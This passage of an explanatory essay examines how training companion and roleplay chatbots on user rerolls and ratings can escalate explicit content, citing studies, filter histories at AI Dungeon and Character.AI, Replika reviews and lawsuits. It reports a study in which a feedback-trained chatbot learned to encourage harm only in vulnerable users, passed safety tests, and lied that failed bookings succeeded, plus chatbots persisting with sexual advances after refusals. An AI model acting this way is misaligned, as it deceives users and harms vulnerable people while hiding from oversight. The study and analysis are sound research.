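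These percentages are shares of adventures, so they don't show how many players wrote explicit ones. The engineer kept at most five adventures per user, which stopped the heaviest players from dominating the sample but still let one person count five times. If everyone who wrote explicit adventures wrote five of them and everyone else wrote one adventure each, the published totals would mean that only about 8% of players wrote anything explicit. The same totals are also consistent with every player having written one explicit adventure. The engineer's report nevertheless claims that "almost half of the userbase" was involved in such stories, and Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* repeated the claim.

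Public discussion gives a very different impression. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used three language models to sort 5,504 posts from Reddit communities about AI companions. Of the 970 posts mainly about the writer's own relationship with a bot, 73 (7.5%) focused on sexual roleplay, while about 46% focused on companionship and about 46% on romance.

Public posts probably understate private use. Some forums ban explicit material, and people may not want to discuss their sexual fantasies with strangers. Each post could have only one main topic, so a post about companionship that also mentioned sex counted as companionship. The search terms, which included "soulmate" and "live without", also favoured posts about attachment. People also often post because something has gone wrong. Fabes cites *Technically Love* (2026), which found that even posts by people who described a romance with an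 AI were mostly about technical problems, moderation and unwanted behaviour by the bot.

Chat logs are better evidence. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 American adults who used Character.AI. Romantic or intimate roleplay occurred in 68% of the sessions, and "risky and dark" roleplay, meaning illicit or taboo scenarios, in 31%. Of the donors who used the app mainly for entertainment, 79% had at least one chat with a romantic element. The donors chose which chats to share, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Romance seems to interest a majority of Character.AI users, but the category covers everything from a first date to a sex scene, so it doesn't show how many people wanted explicit replies.

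WildChat, a much larger set of logs, shows how far a few people can dominate. It is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, recorded with users' consent through a free website between April 2023 and May 2024. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used a language model to classify the 573,000 English conversations in WildChat. It found that 34% asked for fiction, including roleplay, and 10% were sexually explicit. The classifier missed about three in ten of the explicit conversations in a hand-labelled sample, so 10% is probably too low.

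About 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that WildChat's English conversations came from about 10,000 people, so this group can't have been much larger than 200. When they counted only one conversation per person, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. If explicit conversations were equally concentrated, the same correction would reduce their share from 10% to about 2%.

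WildChat's users weren't typical. The site needed no account and had looser limits than ChatGPT, which may have attracted people who wanted a lot of text or wanted to test what the model would write. A companion app's conversations could be spread more evenly across users. But a count of conversations can clearly be a poor measure of how many people want something, and a developer who trains on every click is relying on this kind of count.

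### How few users can outweigh the rest

The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose seekers discard 60% of mild replies and 10% of explicit ones, while other users discard 10% of mild replies and 50% of explicit ones. The developer labels every discarded reply bad and every kept reply good, then pools the labels. If seekers supply a share s of the labels, the shares marked good are

explicit replies: 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.4s

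mild replies: 0.4s + 0.9(1 − s) = 0.9 − 0.5s.

The two are equal when s is 4/9, or 44%. Above that, the pooled labels favour explicit replies, even if most labels come from people who prefer mild ones. Seekers need less than half because their preference is stronger. They keep explicit replies 50 percentage points more often than mild ones, while the others keep mild replies 40 points more often than explicit ones.

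If seekers are 10% of users, each must supply 7.2 times as many labels as another user for the group to reach 44% of the total. Rerolling produces labels too, so seekers can reach that share without chatting 7.2 times as much. Suppose 5% of replies are explicit and everyone rerolls until satisfied. A seeker then discards 57.5% of replies and needs an average of 2.35 draws per turn, while another user discards 12% and needs 1.14. Seekers therefore supply about twice as many labels per turn, so they reach 44% with 3.5 times as many turns as other users.

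| Seekers' share of users | Labels per seeker, relative to another user | Turns per seeker, relative to another user |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39 times | 19 times |
| 5% | 15 times | 7.3 times |
| 10% | 7.2 times | 3.5 times |
| 20% | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |

Seekers can outweigh an indifferent majority much more easily than one that dislikes explicit content. If the other users discarded only 20% of explicit replies instead of 50%, seekers would need to supply just 17% of the labels. If seekers made up 10% of users, their extra rerolls would be enough to exceed that share, even if they chatted no more than anyone else.

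The type of label also affects how many turns seekers need. If the developer in the original example used pairwise labels, seekers who make up 10% of users would need only about 1.7 times as many turns as other users, instead of 3.5 times.

No roleplay company has published the figures needed to check whether seekers supply this much of its data. In WildChat, the heaviest 2% of fiction users averaged roughly 200 times as many fiction conversations as the rest, which is far beyond anything in the table. But heavy users aren't necessarily seekers. The most prolific one restarted the same piece of fan fiction thousands of times, and it was about a video-game character unexpectedly going into labour. A few people who wrote huge numbers of gentle stories would keep intensity down.

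Heavy users seem to generate more versions of the same story. Gupta and colleagues calculated how often people reused an opening prompt or a near copy of it, which has much the same effect as a reroll. The average was 42% among people with at least two fiction conversations and 69% among the heaviest 2% of them. Some of that gap exists because someone with thousands of conversations has more chances to repeat a prompt. Gupta and colleagues also suspect that many people repeat prompts because they enjoy reading variations, not because they dislike the first story. A developer who marked each earlier version as bad would misread these people, most often the ones who supply the most data.

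The simplest remedy is to give every user the same total weight. If seekers were 10% of users, the pooled labels would then be good for 54% of explicit replies and 85% of mild ones, clearly favoring mild replies. The cap that Nie and colleagues placed on each character doesn't equalize users' weight, because someone who chats heavily with many characters could still have a large influence.

### Why seekers may not need to outweigh anyone

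The calculation so far assumes that the reward model learns one preference for everybody. A reward model that takes the conversation as input can learn that users favor explicit replies in some chats and reject them in others. Seekers then only need to outweigh other users in chats similar to their own.

Suppose an app has 10,000 users, of whom 2% are seekers, and everyone supplies the same number of labels. Across the whole app, the labels strongly favour mild replies. But suppose a cue, such as a particular type of character, appears in the chats of 90% of seekers and 1% of other users. That is 180 seekers and 98 others, so seekers supply 65% of the labels in chats with the cue. Users keep 76% of explicit replies and 58% of mild ones in those chats, compared with 50% and 90% in all other chats.

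A reward model that learned the cue would favour explicit replies in chats where it appears and mild ones elsewhere. Best-of-N or retraining would then give users two versions of the same app. The cue has to be fairly specific, because if more than about 2.3% of the other users shared it, the labels in chats with the cue would favour mild replies again.

Giving each user equal weight doesn't prevent this, since everyone in the example already has equal weight. Equal weighting is therefore an incomplete test of whether seekers are responsible for escalation. The gradient could shrink across the whole app but stay steep in chats that resemble a seeker's, so a developer would also need to measure it separately for different kinds of chat.

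Almost anything in the text could be a useful cue, including a character's name, the length of the user's messages or a turn of phrase. Chai's reward model received a short stretch of recent text, which would often be enough to identify the kind of scene but not the user's longer history.

### Training on feedback from a vulnerable 2%

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn this kind of distinction. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In the most relevant scenario, the model acted as a therapy chatbot for people tempted by things like gambling, drinking or violence.

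A second language model simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the chatbot on both. They then generated new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

Some of the simulated users, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit. The others preferred sound advice. The chatbot also saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

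When every user was gameable, the chatbot began encouraging harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When only 2% were, it still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while continuing to give the other 98% appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned better ratings than encouraging everyone, which would have lost the majority's approval, or encouraging nobody, which would have missed the high ratings from the 2%.

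The word "gullible" might have made gameable users too easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, apparently with an even mix of the two kinds of user. In one version the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, with red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the difference even faster than before, so a cue can work without any obvious connection to what the user wants. In another version there was no profile, and the opening messages gave few clues. The chatbot struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

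### What the safety tests missed

Williams and colleagues then ran the trained models through standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original.

The likely reason is that the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. Averages also hide changes of this kind. If a model began writing explicit replies to 2% of users and changed nothing for the rest, the share of explicit replies, averaged over all users, would rise by at most two percentage points. A roleplay company that checked only the average might dismiss this as noise. It would be more likely to notice the change if it tested the model on real conversations from the training data,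 sorted by how users had responded.

Asking the chatbot to reason before it replied didn't solve the problem either. Williams and colleagues read samples of this reasoning and found that the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

They also tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

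The other approach was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. One of the several versions tested used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere. In the therapy scenario, filtering removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

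In another scenario, filtering changed the kind of harm. A chatbot was supposed to book tickets, but the booking tool always failed, and users gave low ratings when it told them so. Without filtering, the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, but with filtering it tried to talk users out of the trip instead. This was harder for the filter to detect, even though its instructions included the fact that users couldn't see the error and listed hiding it as an example of deception.

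A roleplay company that removed explicit replies from its training data might get a similar result. If seekers also liked heavy innuendo, and the filter didn't remove it, the model could learn to write innuendo for users who resemble them. This is only an analogy, because none of the scenarios involved sexual content or fiction.

### How far the experiment applies to roleplay

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because 2% of users was enough. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on feedback made models better at misleading real people about whether an answer was correct. Training on gameable feedback also made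 harmful replies more common in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

The later GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment with hearts make it more plausible that feedback from real users can change a model in ways its developer didn't intend. But neither company published separate results for users with different tastes, which would be needed to detect targeting. Extending the findings from simulated users to real ones is therefore still an inference, particularly for roleplay.

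Users reveal a great deal about their tastes through the character they choose and the way they write, which might make targeting easier in roleplay. Targeting might also be less necessary there, because carry-over from earlier replies may be enough to make a seeker's chat explicit. A developer could separate targeting from carry-over by giving the original and retrained models the same conversations and comparing how explicit their next replies are.

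### Whether this is only personalisation

An app that writes explicit replies for adults who want them and mild ones for everyone else seems to be working as it should, and it is certainly better than one where a small group has made everyone's replies explicit. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot was different, because encouraging someone to gamble or steal does harm even if it pleases them.

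But the context can misidentify people as seekers. In the example with 10,000 users, 98 of the 278 people whose chats contained the cue (35%) weren't seekers, and the reward model would still favour explicit replies for them.

Williams and colleagues observed errors of this kind when they gave both groups of users identical opening messages, so that the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. If the groups were equal in size, about one in five harmful conversations would have involved someone who didn't reward harm. If gameable users were only 2% of the population and the error rates stayed the same, that share would be 93%. However, Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on the mix of users, since mistakes would lower the chatbot's ratings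 more if gameable users were rare.

Personalisation also fails when the app identifies a taste correctly but the user is a child. A 15-year-old who rerolls until a reply is explicit produces the same labels as an adult doing the same, so the developer can't tell them apart from preference data alone. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi among the most popular companion services for children in that country. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of Character.AI's official Discord server, found that members knew many users were minors. In March 2025, members ran their own poll on the youngest age at which someone should use the app unsupervised.

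Some adults may be vulnerable too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, and those who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than others. The difference was larger among more intensive users, who would also tend to supply more labels. But heavy use in general was associated with higher well-being, and the survey doesn't show whether companionship use lowers well-being or unhappy people seek it out. It doesn't link well-being to explicit chats either. Still, a developer who trains on every click could be giving extra weight to some users who are struggling, and couldn't identify them from their ratings or rerolls.

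## How content filters change what rerolling selects

In the examples so far, users could see every reply the model wrote. Many apps first filter out replies that break the content rules. Removing the most intense replies limits how intense a reply users can keep, but it also makes some of them reroll more.

### A cut-off on the candidates

In this hypothetical example, a model's replies are spread evenly across intensity levels 1 to 10, and a user rerolls until one reaches level 7 or above. Without a filter, four of the ten levels qualify, so the user generates 2.5 replies on average and discards 1.5 milder ones for each one kept. The kept replies have an average intensity of 8.5.

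Now suppose a filter blocks levels 9 and 10, so only levels 7 and 8 can satisfy the user. The user needs five draws on average to get one reply to keep. Of the other four, one is blocked and three are mild replies that the user discards, which is twice as many labels against mild text as without the filter. The kept replies average 7.5, one level lower than without the filter but still two levels above 5.5, the average of everything the model writes.

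| Levels blocked | Average of visible replies | Average of kept replies | Mild replies discarded per kept reply | Blocks per kept reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 9 and 10 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

In every row, the kept replies average three levels above the visible ones. A stricter filter therefore lowers the maximum intensity, but the user's choices still raise intensity just as far above the app's ordinary output. The gap is constant only because these replies are evenly spread across the levels, and a real model's replies wouldn't be.

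The table's figures also apply only if users keep rerolling until they succeed. A user who stops after three draws has a 78% chance of success without a filter and a 49% chance with one that blocks levels 9 and 10. A user who wants level 9 can't succeed on the filtered app, and supplies only negative labels on the outputs it does show.

Some apps don't show users that a reply was blocked. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, AI Dungeon generates several replies to each message so that it can replace one that fails the filter. The user in the example would then see four replies instead of five and would still discard three mild ones. The log would not show that the filter had caused half of those discards.

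### Whose labels the filter multiplies

The filter doubles the labels against mild text from users who seek intense replies, but it also halves the labels against intense text from users who want mild ones. Suppose users in the second group keep levels 1 to 6 and discard anything higher. Without a filter, they discard 0.67 intense replies for each reply they keep. A filter that blocks levels 9 and 10 removes half of the intense replies before these users see them, so they discard 0.33.

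Filtering makes it easier for seekers to determine what a reward model learns. If everyone takes the same number of turns and the developer pools the labels, intense replies do as well as mild ones when seekers make up 40% of users on the unfiltered app, but only 25% on the filtered app.

However, a filter can drive seekers away. *Technically Love* found that people unhappy with moderation often asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly ones with looser rules on erotic content. If enough seekers leave, their share of the labels could fall despite the extra rerolling.

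### How to log a blocked reply

A developer who trains on the log needs to distinguish discarded replies, which a user saw and rejected, from blocked replies, which nobody saw. A blocked reply carries no information about what the user wanted.

If the log counts blocks as discards, every reply at levels 9 and 10 becomes a bad example. The company doesn't want those replies anyway, but the filter's mistakes become bad examples too. If the filter wrongly blocks a vampire story for mentioning blood, the reward model is trained as if users disliked blood in vampire stories.

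Leaving blocked replies out altogether causes a different problem. The reward model then has no training examples above level 8, and if seekers' labels dominate, it learns that higher is better and may well extend that trend to levels 9 and 10. If it does, and the app ranks candidates before filtering them, best-of-4 would choose a forbidden reply 59% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the four candidates is at level 9 or 10. A reply picked at random would be forbidden 20% of the time.

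The safer method is to give blocked replies their own label, exclude them from the preference data and use them to train a separate safety score. The log should also record what the user saw instead, because a reroll pressed after a warning isn't a judgement on any reply.

Filters can also distort labels based on whether the user stays. One Character.AI user told 404 Media that they sometimes close the app when the filter keeps appearing. Under Chai's continuation rule, the last few replies before that exit would all count as bad, even if the user had enjoyed them. No roleplay company seems to have published how it logs blocked replies.

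When the model itself writes a refusal, the user does see it. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* explains to players that a popup comes from the filter, while an apology inside the story comes from the model. A negative label on a needless apology fairly reflects what the user thought of it. Meta didn't have to infer such failures from rerolls, because Nie and colleagues had annotators check every round for false refusals.

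### Training on replies just below the limit

Removing blocked replies from the training data doesn't make the rest representative. In the example, every reply the user keeps is at level 7 or 8. A model trained to match those replies would average 7.5 instead of 5.5, even though every training example passed the filter.

The new model would not imitate its training text exactly, so some of its replies would cross the limit. If its replies were spread evenly over levels 5 to 10, they would still average 7.5, but the filter would block a third of them, up from a fifth before training, even though the company had trained only on permitted text.

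Meta removes unsafe conversations before training, which limits how unsafe the training examples can be but not how many fall just below that limit. A developer could check whether kept replies cluster there by storing the safety classifier's score for each reply, not just whether it passed, and comparing the scores of kept replies with those of the model's ordinary replies.

In their therapy-chatbot experiment, Williams and colleagues found a similar weakness in filtered training data, where borderline examples were enough to teach harmful behaviour. The only evidence for roleplay is an anecdote. AI Dungeon once had an optional safe mode that screened out replies containing certain words, and Wired reports that some players thought it improved the erotic writing because the text relied more on analogy and euphemism. This required no retraining. A word filter removes the bluntest replies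 and leaves suggestive ones, so the permitted text can still be sexual.

### Wrongful blocks

A filter also makes users who want nothing explicit reroll more. Suppose someone is playing out a sword fight, and half of the model's replies are lively and the rest are flat. Without a filter, the user discards an average of one flat reply for each lively one kept. If the filter wrongly blocks half of the lively replies as forbidden violence, the user needs an average of four draws to get a lively reply, because two are flat and one is blocked.

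The number of labels against flat text has doubled, as it did for the seeker. A developer looking only at the log would see someone who rejects tame replies and keeps the boldest ones available, and might conclude that the user wanted more violence than the app allowed. Counting rerolls is therefore an unreliable way to identify seekers on a filtered app.

### AI Dungeon's filter

The best-documented case of wrongful blocking is AI Dungeon in 2021. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* says the company learned early that year that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children, and that it raised the matter with OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models. Wired gives OpenAI a larger role, reporting that OpenAI's new monitoring system found such stories and that OpenAI demanded Latitude act. Both accounts say OpenAI wanted tighter control. Latitude says it had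 to choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked all sex and fantasy violence.

Latitude built its own filter. Players noticed it in late April, and Utah Business dates the company's first public explanation to April 27. The filter was supposed to catch only sexual content involving minors, and Latitude promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity. But one player told Vice that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after a swear word, and had stopped a mother in another story from hugging her children goodbye. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, conceded to Vice that both flags were errors. Other players complained to Wired that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop".

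This filter differs from the cut-off example because it targeted a subject rather than a level of intensity. It was supposed to allow explicit scenes between adults, but it could block a harmless family scene. Such mistakes would have made ordinary players reroll or rewrite, but Latitude has not published reroll counts from before and after the filter was introduced.

It is also unclear how common the mistakes were. Latitude later wrote that they made it hard even for players who understood the policy to create stories, but Screen Rant reported that the system mostly worked and that false flags seemed to be the exception. Latitude adjusted the filter over time, so both accounts may be accurate.

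Some of the forbidden content started with the AI. Community members found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. Latitude removed the text and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model contained such text too. As a result, Latitude's automatic system banned some players for passages the AI had written. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* suggests that the behaviour of a few users had spread because the AI treated all input as valid. Latitude's explanation, that the content came from the training data, is simpler and better supported, since such data can produce this content without any selection by players.

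In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff read flagged stories. It also agreed with OpenAI that requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game. Techdirt notes that these replies were slower. The switch also makes the log harder to interpret, because a player who rerolled after a flag might have been reacting to the change of model rather than the content.

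The current rules are much narrower. Latitude doesn't moderate private stories, and the one fixed boundary prevents the AI from writing content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Beyond that, players choose among three settings, Safe, Moderate and Mature, and must confirm that they are adults to use Mature. Latitude admits that the remaining filter isn't always accurate and gives players a button to report a wrongful block, which sends the story for anonymous review. The company can learn of the filter's errors directly from these reports instead of guessing at them from rerolls.

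### Character.AI's filter

Character.AI's limit covers far more. Its guidelines, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content*, forbid all sexually explicit content, pornography and nudity. The company likewise told 404 Media in 2024, in *No Bot is Themselves Anymore*, that it would never support pornographic content. The guidelines also describe a separate model for users under 18, with additional and more conservative classifiers. In terms of the example, teenagers had a lower cut-off than adults until the company ended their open-ended chats in 2025, so a teenager and an adult with the same threshold would have discarded different numbers of responses.

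Many complaints about the filter come from people who wanted action or horror. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a 13-year-old who liked roleplaying with mafia bosses asked for the filter to allow enough violence to punch a character before showing a warning. 404 Media quoted a user who found the filter frustrating because "not every story is sparkles and fun".

The company has accepted part of this criticism. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, wrote in a note to users that the app too often blocked harmless things and promised a less overbearing filter (People Matters, *Character.AI names Karandeep Anand as CEO*). He gave CNN (2025) the example of blood in vampire roleplay. A new chief executive has reason to please unhappy users, but his admission is still better evidence of wrongful blocks than complaints alone.

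That August, TechIssuesToday reported that Character.AI had trained the filter to recognise roleplay better and to stop flagging innocent adventure stories. The company also made its Soft Launch mode permanent for adults after pressure from users. It didn't publish error rates for the old filter or the new one.

Complaints rose again in spring 2026. 404 Media's *Lobotomized* describes a revolt over new content restrictions, age checks, advertising, usage limits and the replacement of popular models with PipSqueak 2. The top comment in the company's feedback thread called the new model far too dramatic, which suggests that some users wanted less emotional intensity.

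According to PiunikaWeb (2026), users also complained that swipes on PipSqueak 2 returned nearly identical replies. If so, rerolling would have little effect on intensity, since users can't select for a trait that doesn't vary. Someone could swipe ten times and get a level 5 reply each time, and no one could tell from the log of rejected replies what they wanted instead.

These complaints don't show how much of the change came from the filter. Users can't see whether a dull reply is the model's first attempt or a replacement for something blocked, and *Technically Love* found that they often blamed shorter or shallower replies on either a new model or heavier censorship. In 2024 Character.AI denied making major changes but said some users might have been in a test.

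### How much the filter explains

The filter explanation is most convincing for how often users reroll. Both companies have admitted that their filters wrongly blocked content, and each block gives a user a reason to try again. If users want more sexual or extreme content than the average reply offers, the arithmetic implies that the selected replies will cluster near the filter's limit, but the only direct observation of anything like this comes from players' comments about AI Dungeon's safe mode.

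Character.AI could test both effects with its own records from August 2025. If the old filter was causing needless rerolls, rerolls in adventure stories should have become less common after the new filter launched. Comparing AI Dungeon's three settings would be less informative, because players choose their own setting, and those who choose Mature probably want different stories from those who don't.

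The explanation is much weaker for escalation. In the example, removing the filter halves the discards but raises the average intensity of kept replies from 7.5 to 8.5. A company that loosened its filter should therefore expect less rerolling and more intense replies. Wrongful blocking is an exception, because making the filter more accurate would reduce the false evidence that users want bolder text.

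Filters also can't explain what happens on apps that permit explicit content. AI Dungeon had few restrictions when it launched in December 2019, and Wired reports that some players quickly came to value how well it wrote sexual scenes. Their taste didn't depend on a filter blocking those scenes. The user in the example also had a threshold of 7 before the filter was added. If users accepted the first reply, blocking levels 9 and 10 would only lower the average level from 5.5 to 4.5.

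## Whether users who do not ask for explicit content receive it

Rerolling within a chat can't make other users' replies more explicit, but training a model on rerolls or ratings can. One way to test for this effect is to check whether users who never sought explicit replies get more of them after such training.

This test can mislead in both directions. Chatbots also turn sexual unprompted for reasons unrelated to users' clicks. And a model could learn to recognise users who seek explicit content, as the simulated therapy chatbot learned to recognise gameable users, and become more explicit with them while hardly changing for anyone else.

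### Complaints on Reddit

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* analyzes, by theme, 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities where people discuss Character.AI. It describes the users who complained that characters turned sexual too readily as a "small community". Far more users complained of too little sexual content. One user posted a screenshot of a character describing coercive sex and included a warning to readers.

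The study gives no counts for either complaint, because its purpose was to record the range of users' experiences, not how often they occurred. About 40% of the posts came from discussions of addiction to the app, so even a count wouldn't show what Character.AI's users generally complain about.

*Technically Love* does give counts, but for a different group, people who posted on Reddit about their own romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. The researchers filtered 1.38 million posts from 60 communities, written between 2017 and August 2025, to find these accounts, and software grouped the results by topic. Of the final 3,292 posts, 665 (20.2%) concerned risky or undesired behaviour by the chatbot.

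Some of those 665 posts describe abrupt sexual advances. Others describe chatbots that forgot the user's name, seemed sentient or had lost interest in sex, and the study doesn't count each kind separately. The filter also removed most people who never wanted a romance, and this test depends on them. The 20.2% therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots turn sexual uninvited.

### Complaints in Replika's app reviews

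Better evidence comes from Replika, a companion app whose users talk to a single character and choose its role, such as friend, mentor or romantic partner. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of the app from the Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. The researchers removed very short and very long reviews, then kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. People then checked the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800.

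App reviews suit this question better than Reddit posts. Someone who installs an app for companionship, receives a sexual advance and deletes the app may leave an angry review, but is unlikely to join a forum for its fans.

In 79 of the 800 reviews, users complained that Replika turned sexual very early, in one case within five minutes. Carry-over is unlikely to explain these cases, because the model had little earlier conversation to copy. In 85 reviews, users described safety measures that failed. The chatbot kept flirting after they told it to stop, set it to act as a brother or voted its messages down.

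If Replika's developer, Luka, trained on votes, those downvotes pushed the model away from sexual replies. Training on votes could then have made it more explicit only if other users' votes outweighed them.

The reviews show that many people reported unwanted advances, but not how common such advances were. The 800 complaints make up 0.5% of the reviews collected, but most people never review an app, and those who do are often angry. A review also leaves out the conversation, so we can't tell whether something the user wrote prompted the advance.

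Changes in the share of complaints over time are more informative than the total. Replika used GPT-2 from March 2020, gained early access to GPT-3 that June, and stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021. By August 2021 it ran on Luka's own version of GPT-2, which Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company had fine-tuned based on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that switching to this less constrained model may have contributed to a rise in complaints.

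This is the closest match in these sources to the pattern that training on users' choices would produce. But Luka had also replaced a large model with a much smaller one, and Kuyda doesn't specify what the feedback was.

The clearest changes in complaints came later and followed product decisions. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. They peaked in December 2022, at 2.97% of that month's reviews, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies too. (The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end two months before that.) News stories probably didn't cause the peak, since it came just before the press began covering the problem. In early 2023 Luka restricted erotic roleplay, and complaints fell sharply.

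### Sexual and romantic text in the training data

Latitude admitted that the data it used to fine-tune AI Dungeon's model contained unsafe text. This shows that a model can write explicit passages nobody asked for even if it was not trained on rerolls.

Ordinary romance fiction could have a milder effect. Compliments in romances often lead to a kiss, so a model trained on many of them may follow a user's compliment with a kiss even when the user meant nothing romantic by it. A reward model that scores responses higher for resembling romance, rather than for being better written, would strengthen this tendency.

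One user quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* suspected that Character.AI's model had learned from fan fiction in which consent is doubtful, while others assumed that characters learn from other users' chats. None of them could check, because the two causes would look the same from inside a chat.

### Character descriptions

On Character.AI, a character's creator writes a greeting and usually a description, and the model receives this text along with the conversation. The same study examined the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random.

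| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

The "intimate" category covers secret crushes and characters described as flirty, as well as established couples. The researchers also found suggestive details in characters that weren't supposed to be romantic, such as a crime boss, described as handsome and muscular, who plays the user's father. Someone who wants a crime story could easily pick a character whose creator had romance in mind.

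Creators can also accidentally elicit unwanted sexual content from their own characters. One user in *Technically Love* was alarmed that a character had become sexually coercive and refused to let the user's own character leave his house. The user wondered whether listing "possessive" among his traits had caused this.

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) tested 100 popular and 100 randomly chosen characters on each of 16 platforms, including Character.AI and Talkie. Each character answered 50 questions from a set of 5,000 designed to elicit unsafe answers. An automated judge rated an average of 65.1% of the answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.

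Characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions about adult content. This shows that the platforms' safeguards often fail, so they are unlikely to block all sexual advances that users didn't invite. The questions were designed to provoke unsafe answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often characters turn sexual unprompted.

On every platform, safety varied between characters by more than chance would explain. But only occupation was significantly related to unsafe answers about adult content, and it barely reached significance. Gender, age, race and appearance were not significantly related. Each character answered few questions about adult content, so the test could have missed other links.

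Popular characters gave more unsafe answers than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Popular characters on Character.AI also had more intimate and more violent descriptions, as the table shows. An app that lists popular characters first therefore steers newcomers toward what earlier users chose, even without rerolls or training.

### Misread context

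A chatbot may treat a friendly message as flirtation, or lose track of what the user asked for. One Replika reviewer mentioned having a boyfriend and wanting only friendship, but the app started talking dirty on the second day. Models also tend to match the intensity of a user's message, so someone who mentions sex while asking for advice could get a sexual reply.

Roleplay makes such mistakes more likely because the chatbot has to distinguish what a character wants from what the user wants. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), which classified harmful behaviour by Replika, found that sexual misconduct made up 16.3% of the instances and often arose from roleplay.

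This explanation works less well when the user has clearly refused. Persistent advances were the most common specific complaint in the Replika reviews (177 of the 800), and some users had written "no" or "stop" several times. A model trained on fiction might treat the refusal as part of the scene, but then the training text would be as much a cause as the misreading.

### Deliberate product design

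The Replika reviews are strong evidence that some sexual content was part of the product. In 93 reviews, users complained that the chatbot started a romantic or sexual conversation and the app then offered a subscription to continue it. Others received blurred sexual images that they had to pay to see. One got this offer at the seventh message, supposedly because the chatbot missed them.

A language model can't add a blurred image and a payment screen to an app by itself, so someone at Luka had to build the feature and decide when it would appear. This doesn't prove that Luka wanted the chatbot to proposition people who had set it to act as a friend or a brother. The company may have trained or instructed one model to flirt and then failed to turn this off in the other modes.

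### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), she alleged that the company used a manipulative, humanlike chatbot to draw him into a sexually exploitative relationship, and that it reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She thus blamed the product's design, and her argument doesn't depend on how the company used rerolls.

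That December, two Texas families filed a *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) against the same defendants and Google's parent company, Alphabet. One of the mothers testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) about the harm to her son's physical and mental health.

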